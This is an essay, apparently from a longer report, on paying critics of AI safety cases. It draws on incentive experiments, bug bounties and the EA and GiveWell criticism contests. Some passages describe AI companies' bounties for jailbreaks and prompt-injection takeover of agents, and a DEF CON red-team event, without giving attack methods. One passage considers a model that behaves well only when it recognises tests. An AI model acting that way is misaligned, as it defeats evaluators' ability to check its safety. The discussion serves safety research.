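*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared no pay, low pay and high pay for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Where pay did help, going from no pay to low pay usually made more difference than going from low pay to high pay. Camerer and Hogarth gathered the studies partly from those they happened to know, and told readers to treat the paper as an informed essay.

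Their explanation is that performance depends on effort and on what they call "cognitive capital", the skills and methods a person brings to the problem. One study they describe asked people to remember 28 checks that accountants look for when auditing a company. Some received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each correct item, plus $5 for each of the top five performers. The second group recalled 12.0 items and the first recalled 9.8. When people only had to pick the items out of a longer list, the second group scored 16.3 and the first 15.8, so the money hardly helped. Effort helps people search their memory more than it helps them recognise something on sight.

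In another study, paying about $2.40 for each correct answer to a judgment problem reduced the share of people who made errors only from 46 to 41 per cent. Among those who did well on a psychological test of perception, the share fell from 44 to 21 per cent. Similarly, The Hechinger Report describes a study of school tests in which the prospect of losing $25 raised scores more among high achievers than among weaker students. Payment seems to help more when people already have the right skills, which is an argument for funders to choose critics first and then pay them well.

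Payment sometimes made people perform worse. In one experiment, participants had to predict which students had won honours, and the researchers gave them a simple formula that was right 70 per cent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66 per cent right. Those earning 10 cents a prediction tended to trust their own judgment and got 63 per cent right. In two studies of puzzles that require an unusual idea, people who could earn money took longer to think of one.

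The puzzle results are worrying because a critic often has to look at an argument from an unexpected angle to find its main defeater. But Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the studies in which payment hurt performance to be controversial, and encouraged other researchers to replicate them. The evidence that payment makes people less inventive is too weak to determine how a funder should pay critics.

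The evidence is better on whether very large rewards reduce errors of reasoning. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. They randomly offered $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer, and the larger sum was more than the typical student's monthly income. Students offered $130 spent about 40 per cent longer on each question, but on most problems they were hardly any more accurate.

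One problem closely resembles the first section's calculation about a clean test record. A disease affects 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening. The test detects 80 per cent of cases, but also comes back positive for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has the disease. It is about 8 per cent, because healthy women are so much more numerous that most of the positive results are theirs. Only 11 per cent of the students' answers came close, and the larger reward did not raise that share.

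Another problem tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. Four cards show an 8, a 3, a green side and a brown side, and the rule is that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Only the 8 and the brown card can break the rule, but people often turn over the green one. Only 14 per cent of answers were right, and again $130 did not help. A critic who examines the evidence for a company's claim without asking what evidence would contradict it makes a similar mistake.

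The exception was a set of questions with a tempting wrong answer, where the larger reward raised the share of right answers from 38 per cent to about 48 per cent. In one example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people resist a first impression but doesn't give them a method they lack. The students seem not to have noticed when they lacked a method, since they were fairly confident in their answers at every level of pay.

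Presenting a problem differently helped far more than money did. When the researchers restated the screening question in whole numbers (10 women in every 1,000) and added a diagram, the share of good answers rose from 11 to 26 per cent. When they turned the card puzzle into a question about which drinkers in a bar might be under age, the share rose from 14 to 57 per cent. A company that wants better criticism could start by setting out its argument more clearly.

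Despite these results, payment could still improve hard criticism. The study was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 4 percentage points on the abstract versions of the two problems, but it could not rule out gains of up to 18 points on the clearer version of the screening question. The students also worked for only minutes, and the $130 led them to spend an average of 72 more seconds per question. A critic's fee might pay for three weeks of work, in which she could look up the right method, consult a statistician or run her own test.

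Over several years, pay can also affect who develops the skills. Camerer and Hogarth point out that expertise can take ten years to build and that incentives surely matter for building it. A reliable income from criticising safety cases might persuade people to train for the work, an effect that an hour-long experiment could not detect.

Researchers who study how pay affects performance have tended to overestimate its effect. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25 per cent when pay went from nothing to the usual amount, and by another 25 per cent when it went up a hundredfold.

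### When a small payment is worse than none

In the cases so far, payment has usually had no effect at worst, but it can do harm if it crowds out other motives. The second critic in the example read carefully because careful reading was worth $2,200 to her. Suppose a $2,000 fee from the foundation makes the work feel like a job and reduces that value to $1,200. She now gains $1,200 from reading carefully and $1,700 from skimming, so she skims, although she would have read carefully without the fee.

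In the best-known study, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave Israeli university students 50 questions from IQ tests and paid each student 60 shekels, about $17, for coming. Some earned nothing more, while others also earned a tenth of a shekel (about 3 cents), one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer. Students paid one or three shekels per correct answer did best, with almost identical average scores. Those paid a tenth of a shekel did worse than those paid nothing extra.

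Gneezy and Rustichini also studied teenagers who collected door to door for charity. According to a summary by the consultancy Zviran, offering the teenagers money reduced the amount they raised, although those on higher pay raised more than those on lower pay.

One explanation is that people infer from a payment what the work is for. A student with no bonus may feel that the $17 already covers an honest effort, while a student who gets 3 cents an answer sees how little the experimenter values each one and may decide it isn't worth much thought. If so, offering a $50 "thank you" for three weeks' work on a safety case could draw less effort than sincerely asking for help without pay.

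Pay had a large effect, but scores varied even more among students who were paid the same. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis in which the median student got 24 answers right at a tenth of a shekel and 37 at one shekel. Within each of the two better-paid groups, the students ranked first and fortieth were as many as 34 answers apart.

Ho and colleagues' 5-cent bonus, by contrast, did no visible harm to the proofreaders' work. That may be because people on Mechanical Turk work mostly for the money and have little other motivation for pay to crowd out. Many people who criticise AI safety plans do so because they fear what will happen if the plans fail. Pay could crowd out more of their motivation, but a fee seems unlikely to make them stop caring about a catastrophe.

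### A game with paid and unpaid reviewers

The strongest warning about paying reviewers comes from a laboratory game. In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács (2013) concluded that material rewards tend to make reviewing worse. According to a working-paper version by Bravo and colleagues, 136 students at the University of Brescia played 30 rounds of a game about trust, with some standing in for editors, authors and reviewers.

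The editor and the author each started a round with 10 units of money, worth 25 euro cents. The editor could pass some to the author. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the author then decided how much to send back. A generous return represented a good paper, and keeping the money represented a bad one. A reviewer saw how much the author had received and returned in his previous turn as author, and rated him negative, neutral or positive. The editor saw this rating before deciding how much to pass.

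Bravo and colleagues compared four ways of paying the reviewers with a version that had none:

| Reviewers' pay | Average passed by editors | Average returned by authors |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewers in the game | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Nothing | 5.07 | 6.87 |
| A fixed 10 units | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| The same as the editor earned | 5.21 | 6.42 |
| The same as the author earned | 4.50 | 4.75 |

Authors returned nearly twice as much when reviewers were unpaid as when they received a fixed fee, partly because unpaid reviewers had higher standards. Unpaid reviewers, and those whose earnings were tied to the editor's, gave positive ratings to authors who returned about a third of what they had. The other two groups accepted a quarter or less, so authors could keep more and still get a good rating. Bravo and colleagues see this as crowding out, in which the fee leads reviewers to treat a moral duty as a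 matter of self-interest.

Tying the reviewer's pay to the editor's worked about as well as paying nothing, but it became less effective over time. On a cooperation index from 0 to 1, this group started ahead of the unpaid one (0.64 against 0.60) and finished behind it (0.56 against 0.67). A journal would also struggle to copy the scheme, as Bravo and colleagues acknowledge, because a paper's value may not be clear for years. The value of a safety case may also take years to become clear.

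The game has two serious weaknesses as evidence about criticism. The first is that the reviewers had no work to review. They saw exactly how much each author had returned, so they didn't have to find flaws or work through a long argument. The game therefore can't show whether a fee makes a critic more or less thorough. It does provide some evidence about how strict people are once they know the facts, which is closer to candour than to thoroughness.

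The other weakness is that each of the five versions of the game had only one group of 27 or 28 students, who kept meeting one another for 30 rounds. A few selfish players early on could have made their whole group less trusting, whatever the reviewers earned. The statistical tests compared the students' individual averages as if each student had played independently, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A convincing test would need several groups for each version.

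Oddly, authors returned slightly more under reviewers who earned more when the author did than under reviewers on a fixed fee. The first group had an obvious reason to be lenient, while the fixed fee gave no reason to favour anyone. Perhaps any payment changes how people see the task, as the theory of crowding out suggests, or perhaps the fixed-fee group happened to contain less generous people.

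The journal trials showed no such damage, either in editors' scores or in how referees behaved after the payments stopped. Because the trials involved real reviewers and papers, they are better evidence about ordinary reviewing than a game played by students, but they provide little evidence about candour.

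## Paying for each verified flaw

A critic earns a bounty only by finding a flaw that a judge accepts as real, but can earn a flat fee for work that merely looks thorough. Software projects have long paid bounties for security holes, and some scientists and AI companies have adopted the idea. Bounties have worked best for faults that a judge can check quickly. They have also attracted large numbers of worthless or trivial reports, and serious critics may earn too little to justify the work.

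### From scope to payout

The organiser of a bounty first defines what people may test, how they may test it, and which faults count. Someone who finds a fault submits a report that explains it, describes the harm it could do, and lists the steps for reproducing it. The organiser's staff follow those steps to verify the fault. If it is real, they rate its severity and pay the reward for that rating, usually only to the first person who reported it. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) quotes a similar description from HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes.

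Suppose our foundation offers a bounty on a safety case, and a critic reports that two of its claims rely on the same test. A judge can confirm this by reading the document. Rating the flaw's severity is harder, because the judge must decide how much of the conclusion would still hold if that test were unreliable.

### When a bounty is worth the work

On money alone, a critic should take up a bounty only if

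p × R > h × w

where p is her chance of being paid, R is the reward, h is the number of hours the work takes, and w is what an hour of her time is worth.

Suppose the foundation offers $5,000 for a flaw that defeats the main inference. An expert would need 40 hours to look for one and values her time at $50 an hour, so the search would cost her $2,000. She thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of finding such a flaw, an 80 per cent chance that the judge will then agree with her, and a 75 per cent chance that nobody else will have reported it first. Her chance of being paid is therefore 18 per cent (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.75), and her expected reward is $900. She would lose $1,100 on average, so she decides not to look.

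The foundation could raise the reward to just over $11,100, at which she would break even on average, but she would still earn nothing about four times in five. Or it could keep the $5,000 bounty and add a base fee of $1,200, which brings her expected pay to $2,100. The two offers cost the foundation about the same on average, but the second is much less risky for her. The foundation should ask for evidence of a real search before paying the base fee, because otherwise she could collect it after only skimming the safety case.

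Someone who knows little about AI might have a language model write a critique in six minutes, which costs $5 of their time at the same hourly rate. If one such critique in 200 is valid, the expected reward for each is $25, so the $5,000 bounty that put off the expert encourages this person to submit as many as they can. A judge who spends an hour on each critique will spend about 200 hours for every valid flaw.

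Small rewards can also draw experts away from the deepest flaws. If the foundation pays $200 for each wrong figure and the expert can find one every three hours, she earns about $67 an hour. Looking for the main defeater earns her $22.50 an hour on average, so she will keep checking figures until there are no wrong ones left to find.

### Scientists who pay for errors

ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers both a base fee and a bounty to check influential psychology papers. Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, launched the project with colleagues in February 2024. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), a reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,150) for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that increases with the severity of any errors found. The paper's authors get 250 francs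 for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

The ERROR project, rather than the reviewer, decides how serious each finding is, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page. The project also chooses the papers and finds the reviewers. When Elson described the scheme on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, in *The ERROR project* (2025), a commenter suggested that an author could plant a mistake and split the reward with a friend. One of the project's leaders replied that authors aren't allowed to nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers.

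In the first review, Russell Poldrack of Stanford examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa. Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature review and found some wrongly copied values. He also found a coding mistake in a figure and several missing studies. None of this changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study. He told The Transmitter (*Bounty hunting for blunders*) that they found more mistakes and made some new ones, and he calculated that everyone had probably still missed at least one error. A bounty review that finds only minor errors may therefore be incomplete.

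For a later ERROR review, Will Lowe examined a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues. The paper had reported that police killed disproportionately many Black people in areas where white residents showed more implicit racial prejudice, even after accounting for the make-up of the population. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* concluded that the original analysis had not properly adjusted for how many Black people lived in each area. With a better adjustment, the link with prejudice was no longer statistically significant, though a link with stereotypes about weapons remained. ERROR called this a major error affecting a core conclusion and recommended a correction. Hehman responded publicly, and posts shared by ERROR (2025) praised his response as a model for other scientists.

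A safety funder would want this kind of criticism, because it undermined a claim in the paper's abstract. But ERROR has no comparison group of reviewers working without a bonus, so we can't tell whether the money helped Lowe find the error. By July 2025 the project had published four reviews, and only Lowe's reported a major error.

Its scope also limits the depth of its criticism. Poldrack said he was only checking whether Wessel had done the work correctly, and wasn't trying to pick apart the paper's design or interpretation as he would in ordinary peer review. In a safety case, though, a company may flawlessly run a test that can't support its claim. A bounty for that kind of flaw would need a broader scope and a judge willing to rule on design.

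ERROR planned about 100 reviews in four years but completed only four in the first 17 months. One reason for the slow pace is that it reviews a paper only if the authors consent, partly because it needs their data and code. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and obtained consent for 17. Authors who doubt their work have good reason to refuse, so the papers ERROR checks may be better than average. A company that chose which of its safety cases to open to a bounty would create the same problem.

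Reviewers are also scarce. They need the right technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors, and they may have to know more about methods than the authors do. Those who qualify are often doctoral students or junior researchers, who could harm their careers by criticising someone senior. A fee of 1,000 francs is small compensation for that risk. Wessel thought $1,000 might persuade a junior researcher earning $58,000 a year to take part, which is about four and a half days' pay at that salary. Poldrack, a senior professor, said he took part because it sounded fun.

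Raising the fees would be difficult on the current budget. The University of Bern gave the project 250,000 francs, or 2,500 per planned review, which is less than a review would cost if the reviewer earned the top fee and bonus.

Asking for corrections without offering money can also disappoint. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Ruben Arslan, another of ERROR's founders, says he received only one submission through an anonymous form for reporting mistakes in his research. The submission was good and led to a published correction, but he decided to offer rewards as well.

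### Software bounties and the flood at curl

Software bounties rarely lack participants. Rethink Priorities estimated that they attract about one for every $50 of prize money, so the average participant would earn about $50 even if organisers paid out all the money, which would pay our expert for one hour. Some participants earn far more, and by 2022, 22 people had each earned more than $1 million through HackerOne. They could use the same skills in one programme after another, whereas an expert on AI safety cases would have few other bounties to try. Organisers also can't tell from the $50 figure how many more people, or how many more good ones, a larger reward would attract.

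Curl's bug bounty shows how a successful programme can go wrong. Curl is a free tool for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The project began paying for security flaws in April 2019 and stopped on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), reported that the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of a little over $1,100 each, and credited it with making curl better.

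The trouble came from reports written with AI. Many described flaws that did not exist, and some included invented evidence. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of submissions had identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Stenberg wrote that three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. Even with three people spending half an hour each, the team needed about 10 hours of work per real vulnerability when 15 per cent of reports were valid, and 30 hours when 5 per cent were.

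LWN, a news site about free software, reports that the team tried other remedies before ending the bounty. The team required people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each submission, but decided that international payments would be a burden and that a fee might deter people with real findings.

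The table shows what happened next.

| Period | Reward offered | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026, on a new platform | No | Down substantially | No figure published |
| March and April 2026, back on HackerOne | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

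Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had gone, although almost everyone was now using AI. It is unclear whether removing the money caused the improvement, because AI tools were getting better at the same time, and developers of many other projects told him that they were seeing the same flood of better reports. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the original problem, but money alone cannot explain the junk, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports during 2025.

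It is clearer that curl no longer needed to pay people to find flaws. In May, Stenberg expected the project to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before the middle of the year, compared with 87 in almost seven years of the bounty. A reward could make the work worthwhile when finding a flaw took a skilled person days. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and the scarce resource is now the time of the people who check them.

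The better reports took longer to check than the junk. Stenberg (2026) estimated in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each one took hours to days. Volunteers also sent detailed duplicates, because several people were running the same tools. In a bounty that pays only the first finder, an expert now competes with everyone who has those tools and has little hope of earning anything from flaws the tools can detect. She might look for deeper flaws that the tools miss, but only if the reward is large enough to cover a long and uncertain search.

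Most of the new reports were not about serious flaws. As of May, every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been low or medium severity, and the most recent serious one was from October 2023. Stenberg said AI was great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they mattered for security. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, along with 23 ordinary bugs. The service rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low severity and one medium (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

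By then the number of reports had become a problem even without junk. Stenberg's weekly update of 24 October describes a stretch that month when the team received about ten new reports a day. It couldn't ignore them because they were typically accurate, though much too wordy, as Stenberg (2026) argued in *ignore the slop*. The project therefore began sending all reports of low and medium severity to a public forum, where anyone could help to assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) notes that over 90 per cent of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. A funder could likewise let other readers of a published safety case assess reports of wrong figures and unclear terms, while paid judges assess the possible defeaters.

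Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who has long sent rewards to readers who find mistakes in his books, has had a similar problem. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that he had temporarily stopped accepting error reports because readers with language models could produce them faster than he could check them. His rewards are usually a few dollars, so greed is unlikely to be the main cause. A funder who invites criticism of a long document should expect a lot of it even if the rewards are small.

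### What AI companies pay for

AI companies mostly offer bounties for misbehaviour by their models and products. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers harmful actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), leaks of the company's confidential information, and ways to bypass its account controls. An attack that uses an outsider's text to take over a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may reward other faults case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company could take specific steps to fix them.

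A separate OpenAI programme pays for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards across a set of questions. In July, OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for methods that defeat a biological safety test it had set in advance. Partial success may earn a smaller award. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what they can say in public.

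The June 2026 forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes similar terms at Anthropic, which offered up to $35,000 for new universal jailbreaks, more than double the $15,000 maximum of its August 2024 programme. Google paid up to $20,000 for the most serious faults in its most important AI products, but nothing for jailbreaks.

The post supports the idea of such programmes but criticises how companies run them. OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six findings, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. That would pay for five hours of our expert's time. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been strict about what counted to save money. Outsiders can't tell, because the company doesn't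 publish which submissions it rejected or why.

The post recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected submissions, where this is safe, with the reasons for each decision. This would help an expert estimate p, her chance of being paid, before she commits a week of work. The post also suggests that language models grade submissions and that companies study whether their bounties help, since the effect may be negligible.

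It also objects to the rule that a fault must work half the time, since someone trying to build a weapon might need a jailbreak to work only once. OpenAI's announcement applies that rule only to the takeover of agents, where an attacker could still do serious damage with a method that usually fails. The rule does let judges verify faults with far fewer attempts. If a fault appears half the time, a judge who tries it five times has a 97 per cent chance of seeing it. If it appears once in 100 attempts, the judge needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance.

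### A bounty for correcting a document

Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, came closer to paying for criticism of a safety case. Participants tested a language model against its model card, a document describing the model's behaviour and limits. To win the main reward, they had to show that the card needed changing. The organisers had deliberately kept the card short, included some statements that people might prove false, and left out some important information.

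After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main reward tenfold, to $500. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that many people had submitted single examples of bad output, which are easy to find. If 99 per cent of a model's outputs are acceptable, a participant needs only about 100 attempts on average to get a bad one. Showing where a model is systematically unsafe takes much more work.

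Suppose that, according to the card, a model refuses 99 per cent of a certain kind of request. One failure is no evidence against this, because some failures are expected at that rate. But if a critic chooses 100 varied requests in advance and the model fails on ten, the card is almost certainly wrong. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, fewer than one in a million such samples would contain ten or more failures. The critic has to design the sample, run all of it and report the refusals as well as the failures, which is a lot of work for the original $50.

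The organisers also added a $50 reward for a valid single example, and encouraged the people who earned it to build a broader case. They reviewed the existing submissions and paid more than 20 of these smaller rewards, mostly for jailbreaks. They then excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier, but still offered $500 for any jailbreak that showed the card needed changing. The organisers wanted the small reward to encourage beginners to take part, but it mostly went to the easiest kind of finding. These changes show what the organisers thought was going wrong, but not whether $500 was enough to fix it.

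OpenAI had a similar experience with its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. According to Rethink Priorities, one researcher thought none of the entries taught OpenAI anything valuable, though they supplied more examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed mistakes in the contest's design, and would in future ask each entrant for a set of examples showing one specific problem.

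### Why a flaw in an argument is harder to verify

A company can check a reported jailbreak by trying it. The person judging the report doesn't need to know how the critic found the jailbreak or share her views about AI risk, and if the two disagree, a third person can repeat the attempt. OpenAI's biology programme makes checking even easier by setting the test in advance.

A judge can't check an argument by running it. To verify the objection that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests, the judge must determine whether the model can recognise them, whether the safety case assumes that it can't, and whether other evidence would support the conclusion anyway. Competent people may disagree on each question. There may also be no specific fix, because the right response could be six months of new experiments or less confidence in the conclusion.

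Critics can turn some objections into faults that a judge can reproduce. Anyone can check a calculation, and a statistician can rerun an analysis like Hehman's with a different adjustment. A critic with access to the model could measure how often it tells a test from ordinary use, and the company could repeat the measurement. A bounty suits findings like these, even when they concern a safety case's most important claims.

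Judges may still disagree about how severe a verified flaw is. Suppose the critic shows that the model recognises 85 per cent of the company's tests. Assume also that a misaligned model would misbehave whenever it failed to recognise a test. If each test had an independent 15 per cent chance of catching such a model, 20 tests would miss it only about 4 per cent of the time (0.85 to the power of 20), and the safety case would survive. But if the model recognised every test of the dangerous behaviour, and the other 15 per cent tested for something else, the 20 tests would never catch it. Two judges who accept the 85 per cent figure could therefore pay $200 and $5,000 for the same flaw.

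## Prize contests for criticism

Judges in a prize contest only have to pick the best critiques, whereas bounty judges have to verify each flaw. Contest judges can therefore consider objections that nobody can settle by running a test. The organiser also knows the cost in advance, but critics risk doing the work without being paid.

Two prize contests held in 2022 both drew serious work from outsiders, and some of it changed the estimates that a large charity funder relies on. But the documented changes are mostly small, and critics of the contests argued that the rules discouraged people from addressing the most uncomfortable subjects.

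### How much work a prize buys

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which entrants buy tickets with work. Suppose a critic puts in work worth x dollars and her rivals together put in S. Her chance of winning is x / (x + S), so with a prize of V her expected profit is

V × x / (x + S) − x

She keeps working until another dollar of work adds exactly a dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when V × S / (x + S)² = 1. If all n entrants are alike, they all do the same amount of work and S equals (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives

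x = (n − 1)V / n²

The table shows what this means for a prize of $10,000, if an hour of each critic's time is worth $50.

| Entrants | Work by each | Hours each | Work by all | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | 50 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $900 | 18 | $9,000 | $100 |
| 40 | $244 | 5 | $9,750 | $6 |

When more people enter a contest, they do more work in total, but each person does less. The expert in the bounty example could justify her 40-hour search if she had one rival, but with 39 she would stop after a morning.

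The model assumes that the entrants are equally able, know how many rivals they have, don't mind risk and care only about the money. It also assumes that entrants who double their share of the work double their chance of winning. None of these assumptions holds in real contests. People who care about the subject may work much harder than the model predicts.

### Why a bigger field can still help

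A funder may care more about the best critique than about the average one. Suppose two critics spend 50 hours each, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding the decisive flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 51 per cent. If 40 critics spend five hours each and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one finds it is 87 per cent, but if each has only a 1 per cent chance, it is 33 per cent. The larger group is more likely to find the flaw only if each critic has about a 2 per cent chance or better, and only if they don't all miss the same thing.

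*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011), a study of 9,661 software contests, found that extra competitors made everyone try less hard but made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more on predictable problems, but when it was uncertain which approach would work, the extra attempts mattered more and the best result improved.

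Checking the figures in a safety case is a predictable task, so a funder would do better to give it to a few people. Looking for an unknown defeater is much less predictable, which favours an open contest. However, someone would have to read every critique, whereas a computer can test the entries in a programming contest.

The size of the prize also matters. For *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) posted translation and programming tasks on Taskcn, a Chinese website where people compete for rewards. Larger rewards brought in more submissions and, unlike in Mason and Watts's study, better ones, possibly because a prize on an open website can attract more skilled people.

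In some of the tasks, Liu and colleagues arranged for a good solution to appear early. Skilled users were then less likely to enter, and the later submissions were worse. A funder who lets critics publish their entries before the deadline might discourage other experts in the same way.

### The effective altruism criticism contest

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In 2022, some of its members held a contest for criticism of the movement's ideas and organisations, which the Centre for Effective Altruism helped to run. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* states that the money came through the FTX Future Fund. The organisers wanted to find errors in existing work, test important ideas, improve the average quality of criticism and support a culture of openness.

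The organizers received 341 entries and disqualified about 45, mostly for being too old. The judges divided $120,000 among 31 entries. Alex Bates received $25,000 for two linked critiques of the models used by GiveWell, which recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. Two other authors won $20,000 each, one for a review of a forecast about AI and the other for a new approach to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist. Seven entries won $5,000 each and 20 won $1,000 each.

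The best entrants seem to have worked harder than the money alone would justify. Under the lottery model, even a single $120,000 prize would draw about $400 of work from each of 300 entrants, or eight hours at $50 an hour. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, which almost certainly took much longer. An outside expert called this kind of work tedious and often thankless.

But the entries overlapped heavily. One judge, who read 170 of them, saw dozens of new points but found that most people made the same points, some of which went back to 2011. The judging was also limited. The panel cast nearly 800 votes, or between two and three per entry, and two people supplied more than a quarter of the scores.

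The clearest change came from an entry that won only $1,000. McGuire, Dupret and Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, examined GiveWell's case for deworming, giving children pills to kill parasitic worms. GiveWell assumed that treated children would earn more as adults, and that this gain would stay constant for 40 years. The critics pointed out that the main study suggested the gain shrank over time, and calculated that deworming was 60 to 70 per cent less cost-effective than GiveWell thought. They later accepted GiveWell's argument for a higher starting value, which reduced the correction to between 10 and 30 per cent.

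Cohen reports in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* that GiveWell then added a decay adjustment to its model and credited the institute for it. GiveWell estimated that making the change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The judges knew of that estimate when they awarded the $1,000. That seems a modest prize for the only winning entry with a known effect of this size, though the judges were unsure whether the critics had modelled the decay correctly. It is unclear whether the prize prompted the work, since the critics researched charities for a living.

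Bates's top-prize entry had less effect on GiveWell's figures. GiveWell concluded that each error he alleged was either not an error or too small to affect its grants. For example, Bates thought GiveWell's assessment of bed nets had left out indirect deaths from malaria. GiveWell replied that it had used deaths from all causes as its starting point, which already included them. Bates also noticed that GiveWell had added a 10 per cent risk of misused money to a 5 per cent risk of false monitoring. The total should have been 14.5 per cent instead of 15, because the second risk applies only to the money that is left. GiveWell accepted his logic but did not make the correction.

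The judges had valued his general lessons about modelling uncertainty more than any single correction, and GiveWell said it was improving the structure of its models in line with his advice. Still, a company that received a similar critique of its safety case might find most of the alleged errors easy to dismiss.

### GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest

GiveWell opened its own contest that September, partly because of the deworming critique. *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (Arjmand, 2022) offered $20,000 for the best entry and smaller prizes for others. It also offered a $500 fee to up to 50 people whose entries met the requirements but did not win. At $50 an hour, that fee would cover ten hours of work, even for a critic who was confident of meeting the requirements but had no hope of winning.

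The contest attracted 49 valid entries, and GiveWell thought so highly of them that it awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight honourable mentions of $5,000. With 39 participation prizes, it paid out $99,500, and it also gave the Happier Lives Institute a $20,000 grant for the deworming critique. The total of $119,500 is almost exactly what the effective altruism contest cost, but GiveWell received about a seventh as many entries. One researcher read all 49 and listed 100 separate suggestions to follow up.

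Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for examining GiveWell's estimates for water chlorination. GiveWell planned to accept some of their suggestions and expected its estimate for one programme to change by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. It declined to add a trial whose results it found implausible.

The other first prize went to Noah Haber, who argued that GiveWell was vulnerable to the "optimizer's curse". Suppose two programmes are equally good, but the evidence for one is much noisier. GiveWell will rank the noisier programme first whenever chance makes it look better than it is. A funder that always picks the highest estimate will therefore pick too many programmes whose estimates are too high by chance. Haber recommended ranking programmes by a cautious estimate, such as the 20th percentile of each programme's possible values, which would penalise uncertain programmes.

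GiveWell took a year to respond in detail and rejected this recommendation. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) argues that GiveWell already marks down weak evidence before the figures enter its models. For instance, it counts only 13 per cent of the income gain that the main deworming trial found. A further penalty would push its estimates below what it believes. GiveWell conceded that it will probably never know which approach is better, because it can't observe the true values.

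GiveWell did adopt a smaller part of the critique, and now plans to publish a range for its most important figures. In one example, it estimates that bed nets in Uganda have 18 times the value of giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27. GiveWell did not expect the ranges to change its grants much, but thought they would expose errors and show readers how uncertain its estimates were.

A third entry led to a lot of work but didn't change GiveWell's estimate. Akash Kulgod argued that adding iron to flour in India was about 4 times as good as cash, not 9 times as GiveWell had estimated. His main point was that the usual blood test threshold overstates how many Indians have anaemia. GiveWell consulted three experts and commissioned a written report from one. A year after the contest, *A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification* (Martin, 2023) explained why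 GiveWell was keeping its estimate. The expert who wrote the report suspected that the study behind the lower threshold had included people who were not fully healthy.

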